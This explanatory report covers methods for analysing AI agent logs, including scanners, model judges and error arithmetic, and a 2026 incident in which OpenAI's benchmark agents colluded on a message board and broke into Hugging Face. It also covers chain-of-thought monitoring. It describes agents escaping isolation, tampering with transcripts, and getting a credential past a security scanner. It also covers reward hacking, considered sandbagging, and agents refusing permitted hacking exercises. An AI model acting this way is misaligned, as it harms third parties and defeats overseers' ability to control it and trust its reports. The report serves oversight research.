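| The agent is safe to deploy | A correct result conceals a dangerous step | OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on purpose before it answered honestly |

Failed runs can also differ in ways the score doesn't show. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code.

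Kirgis and colleagues accept in principle that the remedy for these faults is to build better benchmarks, but they argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Designers also have to find a fault before they can fix it, and the ones in the table were found through logs. People use benchmarks to predict how an agent will do on other work. An agent that finds an answer key online has shown some skill and has, in a sense, succeeded. But that success is weak evidence of how well it would serve the shop's customers, because it would have no answer key for that work.

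### From a question to a scanner

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines the practices of several testing organisations into one procedure. The analyst states the purpose, organises the logs, reads some of them, narrows the question, builds a scanner, validates it, and uses the results. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in logs. It can be a fixed rule or a language model that reads and labels transcripts. Researchers often call such a model a judge.

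The purpose of the analysis determines which errors matter most. An analyst may want to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database. Kirgis and colleagues point out that such events are rare and easy to confirm by hand, so the analyst should build a scanner that misses as few as possible and accept false alarms. An analyst who wants to know how strongly a behaviour affects success has to keep both missed cases and false alarms low, because either can bias the estimate.

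Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the steps on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. The scores were lower than expected, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust them. They read some low-scoring transcripts and found agents calling key steps "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. The researchers then narrowed their question to how often agents refused, which they could measure.

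The researchers' first scanner was a keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases, but when the researchers read transcripts themselves, they found refusals worded differently. So they had a model sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries). On the first small batches, the model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified its role in the prompt.

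A fixed rule is still better where the behaviour has a fixed form. A short program can find every refund made without a prior policy look-up, and it will give the same answer each time. The shop would need a model to find, say, promises of refunds that the policy doesn't allow, because agents can phrase a promise in many ways.

Dubois and colleagues suggest mixing random and deliberate picks when choosing transcripts for the initial reading. Deliberate picks might include runs that nearly reached their message limit, succeeded in suspiciously few steps, or failed easy tasks after solving hard ones. The shop might add refunds just under £100, the amount that needs a manager's approval. Deliberate picks help analysts discover kinds of failure, but they can't show how common a failure is, because the analyst chose them for looking odd.

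A rubric, the written definition of a behaviour, has to settle borderline cases. Kirgis and colleagues' rubric for agents that give in to pressure counts a case only if a clear policy forbids what the customer wants, the customer presses for an exception, and the agent then grants it. An agent that breaks the policy without being pressed has made a different error, which doesn't count. Dubois and colleagues recommend giving the judge examples from both sides of each boundary, an "other" category for unexpected cases, and an instruction to explain before it grades. They also advise splitting long transcripts, since models tend to overlook things in the middle.

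The judge also needs the evidence that the question depends on. Kirgis and colleagues call missing context the most common obstacle to log analysis, and a default setting can cause it. By default, Inspect Scout, an open-source library for building scanners, removes system messages from the transcript before the judge reads it, according to the *LLM Scanner* page of Meridian Labs' documentation. System messages carry the operator's standing instructions. If the shop put its refund policy there and kept the default, the judge would have to decide whether an agent broke a rule without having received that rule. Changing one setting fixes this, but the resulting labels would not reveal the mistake.

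### Tying each label to a passage

A label such as "gave in to pressure" is hard to check if the reviewer has to reread the whole transcript to find the basis for it. Scout numbers the messages, prompts the judge to explain its answer and cite message numbers, and stores references to those messages with the label. A reviewer can then go straight to the cited messages and decide whether they support the label. Dubois and colleagues note that requiring citations also makes judges less likely to report something that isn't in the transcript.

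Docent, from the research lab Transluce, does something similar for whole collections of runs. Transluce's *Search and clustering* describes how Docent's judges return "match" or "no match" by default, along with an explanation with citations. Docent's analysis plans also separate database queries, which give the same result every time, from steps in which a model reads and interprets, so a reviewer knows which parts of an analysis depend on a model's judgement. Transluce's *Docent Agent* explains how to trace a claim in the final report back through the plan to the runs behind it. However, each step can cite only the items it received directly, so when a late step received only summaries, the reviewer has to follow the plan back to the transcripts they describe.

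Long runs make this kind of tracing essential. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built on Scout and demonstrates it on one run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent attempted a machine-learning research project. The run produced almost 13 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), 89% of them from sub-agents. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read it all.

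Transect puts the run on one timeline. Fixed rules extract recorded events, such as the launch of 79 sub-agents and 57 messages from the human operator. A judge labels each of the main agent's 580 outputs with the research activity it mainly served. Every label links to its source, so a reviewer can start from the overview and read the original passage for anything surprising.

The judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis, against 56 as reflecting. Reviewing and writing the manuscript took up about three-quarters of the tokens spent on new work. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have hardly looked for new ideas, or that the judge may have missed hypotheses that came up during other work because it had to choose one main activity per output. They treat the missing labels as weak evidence. The links help more with checking existing labels than with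 finding missing ones. A reviewer can open both hypothesis passages in a minute but would have to read the other 578 outputs to rule out a third.

### The airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks. A model plays the customer, while the agent looks up and changes bookings and is supposed to follow the airline's policy. They evaluated 13 models on pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts. An agent that gets a task right 80% of the time scores only 0.8⁵, or 33%, on that task.

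They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. Both patterns suggest a flaw in the task. They then gave the transcripts, the policy and the answer key to two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether a failure was the agent's fault. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

Half of the tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade, so an agent that correctly refused would fail. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, including a tool that changed the price of a cabin upgrade without changing the cabin. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

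For both averages to hold, agents must have scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Removing 25 tasks that agents nearly always fail would roughly double the score whether or not the tasks were faulty, so the finding depends on the manual check. A separate check of the same benchmark by a team at Amazon gives the manual check some support. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance, since each team flagged about half the tasks.

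Precision and recall measure how well a scanner's flags match human labels. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers judged faulty, so its precision was 23/35 and its recall was 23/25.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
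| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The judges missed few real cases but raised many false alarms, which is reasonable when people will check every flag. The recall figures are rough because there were only 25 real cases. A standard 95% interval for GPT-5's recall runs from about 75% to 98%.

In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer keeps pressing for an exception to the policy. The case study also used a judge to count how often each agent gave in, which the benchmark doesn't score. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to be talked into an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some models would "likely degrade catastrophically" with adversarial customers. That seems too strong for 13 tasks with simulated customers, especially since their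 published precision and recall figures cover the search for faulty tasks and not the count of how often agents gave in. But the difference between the two models would matter to a shop choosing between them, and the benchmark score doesn't show it.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Half of the airline tasks were faulty, whereas a deployed agent may go wrong once in a thousand conversations. That changes how much a flag is worth. Let p be the share of transcripts that are bad, r the scanner's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, which is the share of good transcripts it flags. Then:

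precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the shop has one million transcripts, 0.1% of them bad, and a scanner that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%, so a flag alone doesn't prove a failure. The scanner is still very useful, because bad transcripts are 83 times as common among the flags as in the whole archive. But somebody has to read the flags, which takes about 363 hours at two minutes each.

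The same scanner would appear far more precise in a typical validation. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a balanced sample of each label, which is sensible because a random sample would contain hardly any bad transcripts. In a sample of 500 bad transcripts and 500 good ones, the scanner would flag 450 of the bad ones and 5 of the good ones, for a precision of 99%. The precision is higher only because bad transcripts make up a larger share of the sample. Analysts should therefore take recall and the false-alarm rate from the validation, then calculate precision for the share of bad transcripts they expect in real use. GPT-5's false-alarm rate on the airline tasks was 12 in 25, or 48%. On a benchmark where one task in 20 was faulty, only about 9% of its flags would be right.

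Nor does the number of flags show how common failures are. The shop's scanner flagged 1.089% of transcripts, more than ten times the true rate. If q is the share flagged, the analyst can correct for both kinds of error:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%, which is the true rate. However, when failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the analyst believed that rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, the estimate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. An honest analyst would report a range that allows for this error as well as for chance.

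The alternative is to have people confirm the flags and report only the confirmed cases. That count is a minimum, because nobody has read the failures the scanner missed. The UK AI Security Institute's figures for how often models cheat in its tests are lower bounds for this reason, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute also has people review transcripts to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated its published capability results, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

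Once the analyst has trustworthy labels, they can relate them to outcomes. If 2% of refunds made without a policy look-up are wrong, compared with 0.5% of refunds made with one, the risk ratio is four. That doesn't prove that skipping the look-up causes the errors, since the agent may skip it mostly in confusing cases, where it would make mistakes anyway. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. The shop could run an experiment by requiring the agent to look up the policy in a random half of its cases.

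### What a clean sample can show

The shop could also skip the scanner and have somebody read a random sample. If the reader finds no failures in n transcripts, the shop can be 95% confident that the share of bad transcripts is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound comes from the probability of drawing n good transcripts in a row when a share p is bad, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. After 300 clean transcripts, the upper bound is about 1%.

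In a million transcripts, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures. The archive in the earlier example has 1,000 bad transcripts, and a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). The reader would need 3,000 clean transcripts to lower the bound to 0.1%, and 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. The same arithmetic applies to the scanner. Showing that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 good transcripts with no false flags.

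The rule assumes that the sample is random and that the reader recognises every failure. A reader who catches only half of them has to double the bound, to 2% for 300 transcripts. Reading more transcripts does not help detect failures that leave no mark in the log.

Sampling and scanning work well together. The shop can scan every transcript, then have people read the flagged ones plus a few hundred random unflagged ones. Dubois and colleagues recommend reviewing unflagged transcripts because otherwise the analyst doesn't know what the scanner missed. But a small sample is unlikely to catch very rare failures. Only 100 of the 989,110 unflagged transcripts in the example are bad, so a sample of 300 would probably contain none. To estimate recall, the shop would do better to collect known failures from complaints, or plant some.

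### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using one model to check another is convenient, but the judge may share the weaknesses of the system it checks. Dubois and colleagues list several known biases, including that judges can give higher scores to longer answers and sometimes to their own outputs or those of similar models. A judge that tends to state a refund policy without looking it up could well miss the same mistake in an agent's transcript.

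One precaution is to have the judge label each output more than once. In the Transect example, the judge labelled each output five times, and all five labels agreed for 81.7% of outputs. Repetition identifies unstable labels, but a judge with a consistent bias will give the same wrong label each time. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge this and say that establishing validity would take independent human labels. In their demonstration, the judge and the agent were both Claude Opus 4.7.

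Using different models to review transcripts is better. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, uses three reviewer models to search for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and message numbers. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. On Cybench, it found that GPT-5 had looked up three solutions online and o3 had looked up one.

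Using several judges helps more when their errors are independent. Suppose the shop runs a second scanner with the same error rates over its 10,890 flags. If the errors are independent, the second scanner keeps 810 of the 900 correct flags and about 100 of the 9,990 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags are correct. If it repeats half of the first scanner's false alarms, about 5,000 false flags remain and 14% of the remaining flags are correct.

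The airline data suggest that judges share errors, even when the models come from different companies. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 29 of the same tasks. GPT-5 found only 23 faulty tasks in total, so at least six of the 29 were false alarms that both models raised. Independent errors would have produced about four shared false alarms, though these numbers are small.

Human labels can expose these errors, provided that the labellers don't know what the judge answered and the test set wasn't used to write the rubric. The second condition is easy to violate. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 for the refusal scanner. While reviewing the validation results, they noticed that some agents gave up by claiming the task was impossible, so they added this to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the same validation set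 again. The new definition is surely better, but the second test can't show how well the scanner will do on transcripts that didn't influence the definition, which is why Kirgis and colleagues want a held-out set. The guide also names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it isn't clear which model produced the score. The guide itself advises validating again after any change of model, since models respond differently to the same rubric.

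Validation is hardest for failures that people can't recognise either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), AI-assisted human auditors with full research records achieved an AUROC of only 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. AUROC is the probability that a reviewer gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If human labels are that unreliable, a judge that agrees with them perfectly will be just as poor at identifying bad cases.

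Facts from outside the transcript can sometimes replace human opinion. Pilditch and colleagues checked the references in the agent's manuscript against public registries and could not confirm 18 of 46, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. A reference missing from the registries may still be real, but the check doesn't depend on how convincing the manuscript is. The shop can do the same by comparing refunds with the warehouse's list of returned kettles.

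Access to the transcripts also lets others correct an analysis later, including for faults nobody knew about at the time. Agents on SWE-Bench could look up future versions of the code they were supposed to fix, because the test environment included the project's later history. The benchmark's maintainers had published the logs of leaderboard submissions, so after the loophole was discovered, outsiders could assess its effect on the results, as NIST notes.

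## What the logs showed after the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small team of outside investigators each tried to work out from logs what the agents had done. The case shows how well log analysis works on a real and very large incident, where nobody had planted the failure or knew the right answers in advance.

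The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, the agent has to use a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the agent got in. Some tasks are impossible because the specified vulnerability doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolated environments to contain them.

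### Ten weeks of warning signs

The agents could reach one shared service, an internal server called Artifactory from which they installed software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an agent in a training run left a note there on 12 May, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and by 26 May they were also using the server to reach the internet. People or alarms at OpenAI noticed something on four occasions:

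| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who later handled the July outage didn't know of the board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
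| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked out the server | OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt the server, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The rebuild wiped the old messages and closed the known hole. Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet, and later on 8 July they set up a new message board. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. Agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI's alarm on 19 July came almost eight days after the first command on the Hugging Face server, and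 it concerned OpenAI's own systems.

Responders connected the message board to ExploitGym on 27 June, three weeks before OpenAI stopped the runs. The failures were in getting that knowledge to the right people and understanding what it meant, rather than in recording. The outage was also a lucky signal, since it came from the volume of traffic. Agents that generated less traffic might have kept their administrator access for longer.

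OpenAI's initial view of the problem may have contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Blocking the intruders' way in and carrying on was a poor response because the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company was about to start thousands more of them on the same tasks.

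OpenAI now expects the teams it pages about such alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders had established that the alert was real, so under this new rule they would presumably have stopped the run.

The company also claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it is not an independent test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour in old runs. If the deployed monitor benefited from the same work, it is being judged on an incident that was used to improve it.

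### How Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their records

Hugging Face found the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

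*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline of those events, which relies on logs the attackers left in a sandbox they had used. Hugging Face's own servers would probably have provided a less complete account. The reconstruction made it possible to describe the harm fairly precisely. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to concern ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

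The analysis nearly stalled because the commercial models Hugging Face first tried had safety filters that blocked requests containing real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and this also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An investigator who plans to use a model on attack logs should test beforehand whether the model will accept them.

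Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it didn't know which model was behind the attack, even though it had a detailed record of actions. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records on 20 July using ordinary identifiers. While investigating its own alarm, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that it had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account in its investigation. Neither company had been able to identify both the culprit and the victim from its own records. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

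### The outside inquiry

Hugging Face's records didn't show why the agents had attacked, so somebody had to read OpenAI's transcripts. OpenAI let in three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI published its report.

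They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning text, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay them, but it provided roughly $400,000 worth of model use for their analysis, or about $300 per transcript. The alternative was to have people read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged just one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

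The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on the unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Six gaps in the evidence

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for single actions. OpenAI told the investigators that recovering these would take too much time and computing power, so they estimated the times, and OpenAI retrieved 20 exact ones as a check. Even if the 20 were chosen at random and all matched the estimates closely, up to about 14% of all the estimates could still be badly wrong (at 95% confidence, using the exact form of the rule of three). The times of the main events still look reliable. The investigators put the first leak from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 on 11 July and the first command at around 16:00, while OpenAI's table of events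 gives 04:38 and 16:07. The order of two messages sent a minute apart is less certain.

Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because container resets returned an agent's environment to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript. An unknown share of transcripts ended too early, cutting off the part where an agent would submit its answer, so the investigators couldn't say much about which cheating methods the agents finally used.

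To estimate how complete their transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. This is a sensible check that few log analyses include, but a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If they had found 91 of the messages, the true share could be anywhere between about 84% and 95%. The check also covers only one board. Agents exchanged files through other services too, though the investigators believe these carried only a small minority of the traffic. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the board and the transcripts.

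A more serious problem was that OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain, so they couldn't show how many agents stayed out. The investigators pointed this out, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, some of them also in the first set. The investigators could then work out what share of the board's users had joined the intrusion. They also learned from the wider set that "PHASEONE" in the messages was an agent's name, not a stage of some project as they had thought.

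Nobody outside OpenAI could run the research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either. That was reasonable for a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that outsiders couldn't repeat a run with one detail changed, such as a solvable task or no message board, to see whether the agent would still have attacked.

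The investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. Wijk and colleagues warn that their anecdotes may be too charitable to the agents as a result. They also couldn't rule out deliberate misreporting, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. It would have been useful to check the analysis with a different company's model.

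Agents had also altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither report explains the discrepancy. A tamper-evident log would not resolve it, because an entry can be false when it is first written.

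### Which findings hold up

These gaps are far too small to overturn the finding that the agents co-operated on a large scale. That finding is based on the board and on the transcripts of the agents that wrote to it. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined. Even if the dataset had missed one such agent in twenty, and none of the missing agents had joined, participation would still have been about 86%.

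There is also good evidence that the impossible tasks played a role in the behaviour. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is a correlation, but if the tasks were driving the behaviour, we would expect messages like the first one on the main board, in which an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help.

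The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that went to Hugging Face to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and their reading fits the evidence better. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained by the wrong route, including a stolen one. OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary that most of the agents already had the right flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the route, so those agents could have submitted it. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them.

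Findings that something did not happen are weaker. The investigators saw no agent succeed in deleting messages from the board or erasing its own past transcript. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. An agent could have deleted messages on 19 July, and the investigators had no transcripts from that period to check.

At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. The sudden stop may have limited the damage more than anything OpenAI did deliberately that week. A log of what ended each run would have made the cause easy to find.

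### Questions outside the inquiry

METR had published a proposal for independent investigations of this kind on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. The proposal sets out what outsiders should try to learn about a model's tendencies after an incident. Six of the inquiry's seven questions closely match questions in the proposal. They cover the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, about whether the benchmark itself had contributed.

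The agreement left out three topics from the proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. These topics arguably matter most for preventing the next incident. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. OpenAI also chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July.

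Some of these findings rest only on OpenAI's account. In its technical report, OpenAI says a review of old training runs found that probing of off-limits infrastructure, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents, had increased over a training run that contributed to the research model. The same review process found that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training workload had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, seven weeks before Hugging Face announced any intrusion. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the two events are connected. The outside investigators could not check this because their evidence began in late June.

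## The model's written reasoning as evidence

The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could tell what the agents were trying to do mainly because the agents had written it down. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, includes a comment from one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who described the inquiry as "heavily reliant" on chain of thought. Overseers therefore need to know when they can rely on a model's written reasoning.

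### What the text holds that actions don't

A model that scores badly on a test may lack the skill or may be failing on purpose, and its actions can look the same either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives this example of the limits of action records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case. After a security scanner blocked an internal model, the model took several steps to get a credential past it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the model openly stated the purpose of the steps in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

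*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for reading a model's written reasoning. The position paper is by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. It gives two reasons why this reasoning might reveal misbehaviour. The model sometimes needs to write its reasoning out, and it sometimes does so even when it doesn't need to.

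Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Results can travel from earlier layers to later ones but never back, so if the next step of reasoning depends on a result from the last layer, the model has to write that result down and read it in again. Any long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

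Developers reward an ordinary reply for looking helpful and harmless, so a model has an incentive to leave incriminating details out of it. They reward reasoning models mainly for the final result, so the reasoning text is under no direct pressure to look good. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in a task.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second model read the reasoning of agents on coding tasks and look for reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even when the monitoring model was weaker than the agent.

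The argument from necessity covers only tasks that are hard for the model, and an agent can refund £400 on a guess without any reasoning. Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, it may leave out the part that matters. An agent might need to calculate a partial refund on a six-item order in writing, but never mention that it is granting the refund because the customer threatened a bad review. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of this general kind, in which a monitor could not identify a key influence on the answer even though the model needed its written reasoning to reach that answer.

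### Faithful text and monitorable text

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. It is monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from long multiplication to show that written reasoning can be useful without being fully faithful. Suppose a model writes "42 × 12 = 420 + 84 = 504". It used the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 but didn't write that down, so the text is not a fully faithful account of the computation. A reader who also knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow every step, predict the answer, and notice if the model writes 86 instead of 84.

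Guan and colleagues conclude that complete faithfulness is too strict a standard and may be impossible to measure. Monitorability is easier to test, but it depends on the reader as well as the text. It can fail because the model left out the relevant fact or wrote it in a form the reader can't understand. Monitorability also depends on the question. A shop may be able to learn reliably from a refund agent's reasoning whether the agent applied the 30-day rule, but learn nothing about whether it treats angry customers more generously.

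### The hint experiments

Researchers can't directly compare a model's written reasoning with its "real" reasoning, so they change something and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the written reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on that text. Models relied on their written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

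In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with a hint about the answer and measured how often the models' reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Someone searching Claude's reasoning for the hint would have missed the other 75%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and left out the hints.

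These figures may understate how informative the text is. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later found that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model does not explicitly mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Still, an overseer should give more weight to an admission than to an omission. If Agent B writes that it is refunding the kettle because "these usually get a refund", that is good evidence of how it decided, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that it checked the policy.

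### Measuring monitorability

In OpenAI's evaluations, a second model, the monitor, acts as the overseer. It answers a question about what an agent did during a task, and the researchers compare its answer with the truth. There are three kinds of test. In intervention tests, the researchers add something such as a hint, and the monitor must say whether it influenced the agent's answer. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor must say which steps the agent took. In outcome-property tests, the question is about a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring.

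The headline score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives as a simple product:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that the monitor does not flag. Suppose a refund agent ignores the policy in 50 test runs and applies it in 150. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and correctly flags 40 of the 50, but wrongly flags 15 of the 150.

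| Monitor | TPR | TNR | g-mean² | Share of runs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the reasoning | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 87.5% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Flags half at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |

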